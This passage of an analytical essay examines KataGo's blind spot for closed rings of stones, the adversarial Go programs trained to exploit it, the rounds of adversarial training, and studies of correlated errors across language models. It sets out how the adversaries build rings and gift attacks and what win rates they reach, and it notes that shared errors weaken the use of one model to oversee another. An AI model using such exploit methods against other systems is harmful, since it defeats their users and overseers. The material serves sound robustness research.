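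A ring of 16 stones forms the edge of a five-by-five square. Inside it, eight enemy stones surround an empty centre, which does not touch the ring. Enemy stones also fill the points outside, except for three liberties that each touch one stone of the ring, so the correct count is three. The table shows the estimate of this count at one stone after different numbers of layers. That stone is in the middle of one side and has no liberties of its own. The stones that touch a liberty are three steps away in one direction and four and seven steps away in the other. In the last column, an enemy stone has replaced the corner stone six steps away in the first direction.

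| Layers | Closed ring | Ring broken at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 32 | 12 | 3 |
| 48 | 18 | 3 |

Replacing the corner stone leaves the eight inner stones surrounded, because stones don't connect diagonally. It only stops the ring from closing, and the count is then correct however many layers follow. In the closed ring, the estimate rises by six every 16 layers. A program that counts twelve liberties where there are three will see no reason to defend the group. (In a real game, the ring's owner could capture these inner stones at once, so attackers build inner groups that are harder to capture.)

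KataGo behaves much as this model predicts. Wu edited positions from the attack and found that KataGo judged them correctly once the ring was broken, even when the inner group was still surrounded. It didn't seem to matter whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. KataGo therefore has trouble with closed rings in particular, not with surrounded groups in general.

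Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A version of KataGo with extra training on rings differed from the original in much the same channels. These channels are apparently involved in the failure, but the comparison doesn't show whether they contain liberty counts.

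Wu offered his account without direct evidence from the weights, but he was more than 70% confident that it is broadly right, or at least that convolution and scarce data are together the main reason. His account also simplifies the network. KataGo's global pooling summarises the whole board, so not all information has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. But this summary does not show which liberties belong to which group, so pooling would not obviously prevent double counting.

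A correct method has to avoid counting a liberty twice. A programmer would keep a list of the points already visited, but a network would need extra capacity to carry that record between layers. Wu argues that training put little pressure on the network to develop such a method. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Even when such rings occur, the wrong method often produces the right result, because many of them have enough liberties or eyes anyway. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common in the data and easy for a few layers to recognise, so Wu expects no trouble with them.

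On this account, neither cause would have been enough by itself. If the correct method had been easy to learn, KataGo might have needed only a few examples, and if large rings had been common, it would have lost many games by using the faulty method.

### A transformer trained on its own games

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the role of convolution by replacing it with a vision transformer, whose attention can move information across the whole board in one layer. Wu had written earlier that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

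Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer network with a recipe similar to KataGo's, using only games it played against itself. Training on a convolutional program's games could have passed on that program's mistakes. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the network played about as well as the strongest professionals. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after an opening pattern that had also troubled earlier Go programs and that KataGo had learned from hand-made positions.

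The transformer had the same weakness to rings. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11, and Pelrine beat it with a ring attack of his own.

Convolution is therefore not necessary for the blind spot. Even a 2.5% win rate is informative, because such a weak player wouldn't normally beat a program of professional strength. If each network had its own flaw, an attack developed against one would be unlikely to work immediately against the other. Something the two networks share is a more likely cause.

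In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues call the self-play training process a likely remaining candidate for that common cause, but they later write that the weakness comes from either this style of training or "deep learning more generally". Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because they changed the type of layer but kept self-play, a deep network and the usual way of adjusting its weights. The other programs known to have the weakness probably share all three.

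Self-play may cause the blind spot because both players wrongly evaluate weak rings as safe. Capturing such a ring requires planning many moves ahead, which neither player has reason to do. The mistake therefore rarely loses a game, so training rarely corrects it. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training can fall well short of that.

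The argument for blaming deep learning itself is that it favours simple rules. A transformer could count liberties properly, but it could also learn a local rule much like the one Wu describes, because that rule is right in almost every game. Rings are rare in human games too, so learning from human experts instead of self-play would not obviously help.

Tseng and colleagues mention evidence from a different Wu and colleagues (2024), who combined convolution with a transformer. Their network was more robust than a purely convolutional one of similar size, but it still failed on some ring positions. It had learned from existing games instead of its own self-play. This suggests that architecture can affect how severe the weakness is, and that a network can have it without playing against itself. Self-play could still be a cause, since the existing games included some by self-play programs,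 and few of the games are likely to have contained large rings.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the network and changing how its training opponents are generated. Tseng and colleagues suggest training a population of different players, or using a method like the one behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. If the same network then learned to handle rings, self-play would be the more likely cause. If it still failed, the network and the way it learns would be harder to rule out.

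They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would avoid the problem. The theoretical limits on fixed-depth networks don't settle this, because they concern inputs of growing length, while a Go board has only 361 points. A network could trace a ring of 40 stones in about six rounds by merging neighbouring stretches in pairs, as with the cup swaps. That might fit into 16 layers, but those layers must also compute everything else the network needs from the position. Even if more depth isn't necessary, it could make a correct method easier to learn.

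### Adding rings to the training data

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by changing the self-play data. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. As Go players found new kinds of ring, the developers added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

This defeated the original adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wu reported that two months of training had greatly changed KataGo's predictions for many ring positions, though some kinds seemed harder to learn than others. He took the rapid change as a sign that large rings had been much rarer in ordinary self-play.

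Researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it started winning again:

| KataGo network | Training on rings | Updated adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97.3% at 4,096 visits (original adversary) |
| May 2023 | About five months | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | More than twice as much | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
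| May 2024 | Also included positions from newer attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Tseng and colleagues and the project's page *Positional adversarial training*. The extra positions made KataGo harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness. Each adversary had a different amount of training, so the rows do not form a clean trend. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network made larger, more oblong rings than the original one.

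The attack also became harder for people. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with one of the new ring attacks. But he then beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third try, using the larger rings.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. They started training from an early version of the adversary to encourage exploration, and it learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing, so the adversary's dead group comes back to life. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Double counting around a ring can't explain this failure, so KataGo has at least one other blind spot.

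### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent is not much training, and Tseng and colleagues used far more. They trained KataGo against the original adversary until it stopped improving, trained the adversary against the stronger KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

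Each version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. This is evidence against a suggestion made in the discussion where Wu explained his hypothesis, that a convolutional network might learn to avoid rings in one corner of the board, then forget this while learning about another corner, and so on forever. Tseng and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting to the training data, which still included games from all earlier rounds.

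New ring attacks still beat the final version of KataGo. The last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defence. Another adversary, trained from an early starting point without access to the intermediate versions, also found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defence's computation. It won only 4% when KataGo searched more, at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some general protection.

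The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. To a person, these differences are minor, and all versions are about equally easy to defend against. Learning to defend against one version did not reliably help KataGo defend against the next.

### How much data would be enough?

These experiments show that a convolutional network can evaluate many rings correctly once its training data include them, so convolution doesn't prevent the network from detecting large rings. The known attack stopped working after the developers changed the starting positions of a tiny share of games, which supports the claim that missing data caused the original failure.

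They also show that the absence of rings can't be the whole explanation. The final version in the nine-round experiment had met rings in 18% of its games, a large share, and still lost to new ones. Those rings may have had too little variety, because each round's adversary played much the same strategy again and again. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle was the amount of computation needed, since finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

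This reply can explain away any failure on a new ring, because one can always say that the training data lacked that particular kind. The claim is testable only if researchers decide in advance which differences between rings should matter. They could generate rings of many sizes and shapes, hold back some kinds from training, and measure whether success on the held-back kinds rises with the variety of kinds in training. If it did, more varied data would be enough to fix the problem, but if the network had to learn each kind separately, the problem would be more in how it generalises.

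A person who understands liberties does not need such varied examples, because the rule is the same for every ring. Players can quickly explain the danger to a novice. Both the original network and the heavily trained ones seem to have learned a collection of separate cases instead. Poor coverage explains why the original data did not expose the faulty method, but not why the networks failed to learn a general method from thousands more examples.

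In the thread where lightvector posted, one contributor suggested training KataGo on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board are joined and rings are more common. This would be an interesting test because the rings would arise in normal play, without anyone setting them up by hand.

### Nim, where the hard cases are not rare

Self-play can also fail on positions that come up all the time. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis report that programs trained this way have difficulty learning Nim, a children's game with a known winning strategy. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins.

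The rule uses the sizes of the heaps in binary. With perfect play, the player to move loses exactly when each column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win. The winning move is to take two objects from the heap of 3:

| Heap | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 011 (3) | 001 (1) |
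| Second | 100 (4) | 100 (4) |
| Third | 101 (5) | 101 (5) |
| Ones in each column | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |

Now every column is even, and changing any single heap makes at least one column odd again. Each column is therefore a parity problem, which is hard for transformers to learn. Self-play probably makes learning harder, because two players who don't know the rule win and lose almost at random, so their results give little evidence of which positions are good.

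The rule matters in every game of Nim, so a rarity of suitable positions can't explain this failure. Self-play programs can therefore fail even on positions they meet often. This doesn't make rarity a less plausible cause of the failure on rings, however, because Go allows a shortcut that almost always works, and Nim has no comparable one. Filling one liberty in Go changes a group's count by one and often leaves the outcome the same, and a faulty count gives the right verdict in nearly every ordinary game.

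### KataGo's new networks

Go Magic's interview article *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. KataGo has since changed its architecture. In July 2026, its developers released a version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. Self-play began switching to these networks in late August. By mid-September, the developers reported that training was going well, but suspected that a training problem was keeping the transformers weaker than they should be.

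These networks would allow a better test than the transformer Tseng and colleagues built, which was weaker than KataGo and had far less training. The announcements give no results against ring attacks. A fair test would need new adversaries, since earlier versions of KataGo had already learned to beat the old ones. It would also need a convolutional network trained on the same games, because any improvement could otherwise come from the ring positions the developers have added since 2022 rather than the transformer.

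## How much of a blind-spot profile each cause explains

The failure on rings seems to have had at least two causes, and so do most failures in language models. Because the causes interact, it isn't clear what it would mean for architecture to explain, for example, 30% of a model's blind-spot profile (everything it fails on, and how badly) and data another 50%.

### A share that depends on the order

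An invented experiment shows the problem. Suppose researchers train a network on made-up facts and then test whether it can reverse them. They can change the data, by including each fact in one direction or in both, and they can change the objective, from predicting the next token to filling in hidden words. All four accuracies are invented:

| Objective | Facts in one direction | Facts in both directions |
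|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0% | 95% |
| Hidden words | 85% | 95% |

The gain from each change depends on which is made first. Changing the objective first adds 85 points, and changing the data afterward adds another 10. If the data are changed first, they add 95 points and the new objective adds nothing. The 85-point gain is therefore the relevant figure for a developer who can't add reversed facts, while one who has already added them can expect no gain from the new objective.

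If the effects of the two changes added up, making both would bring accuracy to 180%. Actual accuracy is 95%, which is 85 points lower, because either change alone fixes most of the same failures. Those 85 points can't be attributed to one cause more than the other.

One way to divide them is to average over the two orders:

$$\text{objective: } \tfrac12(85+0)=42.5, \qquad \text{data: } \tfrac12(95+10)=52.5.$$

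The method is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. People chose this rule of fairness, and nothing in the network corresponds to it, even though the results add up to 95 and so look like a real breakdown of the improvement.

The shares also depend on how many changes the researchers try. Suppose a third change, giving every person a single embedding, also reaches 95% on its own, and no combination does better. Averaged over the six possible orders, the shares are now 33.3 points for the data, 33.3 for the embeddings and 28.3 for the objective. The data's share has fallen from 52.5 points, although changing the data has the same effect as before.

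A real experiment comes close to the left-hand column of the table. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained networks from scratch, and on their simplest dataset the ordinary next-token objective left reversal accuracy near zero. Accuracy rose to 99.5% when the network saw a partly blanked-out copy of each sentence before the sentence itself. A network with no causal mask that filled in hidden words reached 100%. One could credit the gain of nearly 100 points to the objective or, just as well, to a change in data coverage, because the gain depended on practice at producing the first item from the second. Calculating each cause's share requires first deciding where one cause ends and the next begins.

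### Do similar models make similar mistakes?

Another approach is to compare the errors of many trained models. If models with the same architecture failed on the same questions and other models failed on different ones, that would suggest that architecture is important.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two unrelated models could both choose the same one.

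Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement depends on what two models have in common. On the first leaderboard, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and coming from the same company with 6.6 points more. More accurate models agreed more even when they had different architectures and came from different companies.

The 7.6 points do not measure the contribution of architecture, because Kim and colleagues identify architectures by labels such as "LlamaForCausalLM" and "Qwen2ForCausalLM". Many models with the Qwen2 label are modified versions of the same few Qwen2.5 models, so they share pretraining data and many of their weights as well as their layers. Llama and Qwen2 models count as different architectures, although both are transformers with a causal mask. Two models of average accuracy with different labels and different developers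 still agreed about 40% of the time. Nearly every model in the comparison has a causal mask and next-token training, so any contribution these make to shared errors is mostly hidden in that 40%.

Some models are related in ways that aren't public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

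Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues (2020) designed for comparing the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

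Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If the observed share is 0.91, then $k$ is 0.5, and the models fail together on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% expected by chance.

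Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

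Models can make similar mistakes without sharing a mechanism, because some questions are harder for all of them. Suppose two unrelated models each answer the easier half of a test correctly and miss 20% of the harder half. Both are 90% accurate, but they fail together on 2% of all questions instead of the 1% expected by chance, and $k$ is 0.11. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was much the same at most levels of difficulty. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain why similarity rises with accuracy, but it could still account for part of the similarity that all models show.

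Research on image classifiers suggests that both data and architecture affect which mistakes a model makes. Goel and colleagues report that Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found early signs that models trained on more data make mistakes that are more like people's. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers were slightly more robust than convolutional networks to deliberately altered images. Other researchers dispute this, and one study found transformers more vulnerable when the change was confined to a patch of the image. Architecture may therefore affect which inputs cause errors without much changing the total number of errors.

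### When shared errors come from the measurement

Some of the newer evidence for shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their architecture or training data. The high correlations show that these models give little independent information about the same event, but they don't show that the models share a blind spot.

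The multiple-choice format can itself create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller pattern remained when that model was removed.

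The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and finds that they share some wrong answers, which they give with high confidence. In one case, all four models chose D where the key listed B, which could reflect a shared misconception or a faulty question. Only 12 questions were answered wrongly by both sides, and the agreement on them was not statistically significant.

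### Models that share both a design and a web

Even with a perfect measure of shared errors, the main difficulty would be telling their causes apart, because most large language models are transformers and most have learned from much the same public web pages. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data, training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons for the correlated errors, and its results fit all three. To separate these causes, researchers need models that differ in one respect and match in the others.

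Comparing Mamba models with transformers helps show how much of a blind-spot profile architecture explains. Mamba models are state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of letting each position attend to all earlier ones. The company behind the Falcon models has released both a Mamba and a transformer with about 7 billion weights, and Goel and colleagues compared these with each other and with transformers from two other developers. In the table, zero means no more similarity than the models' accuracies would produce by chance.

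| Pair of models | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base versions support this, since the two Falcon models are more similar to each other than to any outside model. But the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon Mamba. In all four comparisons with an outside model, replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba cuts the similarity by more than half.

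This doesn't establish that architecture is the reason. Goel and colleagues chose outside models about as accurate as the Mamba, but didn't do the same for the Falcon transformer. In Kim and colleagues' list, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer scores 41% and the Mamba 34%, and more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. It is also unclear whether the two Falcon models were trained on the same data.

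*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a study of document classification, has the same problem. The errors of models with a causal mask overlapped more with each other than with those of RoBERTa, an older model that has no causal mask and was trained to fill in hidden words. The mask or the training objective could explain that difference, but so could RoBERTa's much smaller size or different training text.

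Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made a much better controlled comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV (a modern recurrent network) with 130 to 169 million weights each. All three used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same passages in the same order, about 2 billion tokens in all. They repeated this with six random starting points, then measured the probabilities the models gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From training step 80 to the end at step 4,000, the correlation between any two models' probabilities was at least 0.93, whether or not they had the same architecture.

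So the choice between attention and a running summary hardly matters for predicting ordinary words, at least in small models, but the same may not hold for blind spots. Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to its context. Any decent next-word predictor will pick these up, so a high correlation is likely. A correlation of 0.93 also leaves about 14% of the variation unshared, and a model could fail every letter-counting question without visibly changing an average over ordinary words.

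The experiment also held constant several of the factors that matter most for the failures in earlier sections. All three models read the same tokens, processed them from left to right and predicted the next one. A Mamba model trained this way would probably also have trouble reversing facts, because neither its data nor its objective would train it to do so.

Researchers have varied these factors when studying single failures. Jeon and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a next-token model on the same pairs of letters, and only the diffusion model learned to reverse any of them. Rabe and colleagues changed the embeddings and kept the text the same. Extending this to a whole profile would mean training several kinds of model on identical text and testing each on the same long list of known failures. The results would probably differ too much from one failure to another for an average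 to mean anything.

### Four claims about narrow data

The persistent failures of language models refute the self-play explanation only if it claims that blind spots arise solely from narrow data. They do not refute the claims that narrow data always produce blind spots, that narrow data caused the blind spot in Go, or that broader data would leave fewer blind spots.

Language models have blind spots even though they learn from an enormous variety of text. The text could still be too narrow in the ways that matter for those failures, but that explanation could be given for almost any failure, including failures on new kinds of ring. Other cases do count against the claim that narrow training data causes blind spots. Networks that can't learn parity fail on the same kind of strings they train on, and programs that learn Nim through self-play encounter the difficult positions in every game.

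When a model fails despite broad training data, the architecture isn't necessarily at fault, because the form of the input can also contribute. Wang and Sun come close to blaming the architecture by default when they infer that transformers lack the necessary inductive bias, on the grounds that web text contains more than enough examples to learn the rules of reversal from. But in their experiments, a standard transformer learned to reverse facts once each person had a single embedding. This suggests that transformers lack a bias towards the right solution when names consist of several tokens, so the form of the input is part of the explanation.

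Narrow data produce a blind spot only if the network also generalises in the wrong way. Networks constantly handle cases missing from their training data. A Go program soon reaches positions it has never seen and usually plays them very well. Wang and Sun's transformers reversed facts they had seen in only one direction, and Sims and colleagues' small model could add numbers tokenized in ways it had not seen.

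A weaker version of this claim is more plausible, in which narrow data makes it very likely that a program has some blind spot but does not determine which one. A large network probably has many faulty methods that survive because they are nearly always right in training, as Wu suggests for liberty counting. The gift attack fits the weaker version. KataGo had trained under the rule against repeating positions, and its input marks the moves that this rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo under other rules either. A program this strong presumably had little practice against opponents who set up such a pointless exchange.

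Narrow training data, which lacked ring positions, was a cause of the blind spot in Go in the ordinary sense of the word. The best evidence is that the original attack stopped working once training included those positions.

However, it wasn't the only cause. With 16 or more visits, each version of KataGo in the nine-round experiment usually beat the adversary it had trained against, but with almost no search it was still vulnerable. The network had trained on plenty of examples of exactly this attack, yet its output was still unreliable without search to correct it.

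It's also doubtful that self-play made the data narrow, since large rings are rare in human games too. The shortage may come from sensible play in general, because an opponent has to play quite strangely to build such a ring, and strong players, human or program, have little reason to do so.

As the invented table helps show, if either a better way of counting liberties or enough examples of rings in the training data would have prevented the failure, then both the way the network generalises and its data were causes, and asking which was responsible for more than half makes no sense.

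The most useful claim in practice is that broader data would leave fewer blind spots, and several results support it. Suitable training data largely fixed Mistral-7B's trouble with the middle of a text, helped vision models with small visual differences, and made KataGo much harder to beat with rings.

These successes mostly come from data chosen to fix a known failure. Variety alone isn't always enough. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, and it still couldn't reverse the facts. Broad data can even introduce a gap, like the one between "after" and "before" that Veitsman and colleagues traced to pretraining.

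Blind spots are also hard to count. In each of the nine training rounds, KataGo learned to beat one more version of the ring attack, which could be described as removing nine blind spots or as partly removing one. Broader data probably do reduce how often a program fails in ordinary use, but its safety against an opponent who looks for weaknesses depends on how hard the next one is to find. Full protection seems far off, since Tseng and colleagues' defended networks rarely won every game even against the adversaries those networks had trained against.

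If broader training removes the unusual failures and leaves the common ones, models will make fewer mistakes, but different models' remaining mistakes will be more alike. This would be a further problem for anyone who relies on one model to check another. The pattern would match the trend that Goel and colleagues found, which is why they worry about using language models to supervise each other.

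### The failures that people remember

Which failures get studied may distort any estimate more than the choice of method does. People still discuss the reversal curse and letter counting because these problems lasted for years. If a failure disappears with the next, larger training run, researchers have little reason to study or name it.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose early models had 100 failures, each with a single cause. More data remove most of those caused by missing data and few of those caused by architecture or representation:

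| Cause | Early failures | Removed by more data | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Architecture or representation | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Architecture and representation caused 20% of the failures in the original list and 69% of the 26 that remained after the extra data was added. Both figures are correct, but 69% is not the share of all blind spots due to these causes, because it leaves out the failures that the extra data fixed.

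Selection also works in other ways, through the choice of test cases and models. Tong and colleagues' test consists of CLIP's worst cases, and researchers who study models' internals mostly use small open models. These have trained on less text than the largest systems and may have more failures that further training would remove.

The Go results depend on where the search for attacks began. Tseng and colleagues report that most of the reliable attacks they found involve rings. But most of their adversaries were trained from one that already used rings, so it's no surprise that they found more ring attacks. Two adversaries started from an earlier version that had not yet learned the ring attack. One found the gift attack and the other found a new kind of ring. This is some evidence that rings are an unusually easy weakness to find, but two searches are far too few to estimate what share of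 KataGo's weaknesses involve rings.

A fairer estimate would need a list of tasks that researchers choose before they know which ones models will fail. They could draw simple tasks at random from a large collection, measure how well people do on them, and keep every task even after models have learned it. They could then train matched models, varying the data, tokens, objectives and layers separately and in combination. This would show how many failures each change removes on its own and how many disappear only when two changes are made together, though it still wouldn't give a single percentage for each cause.
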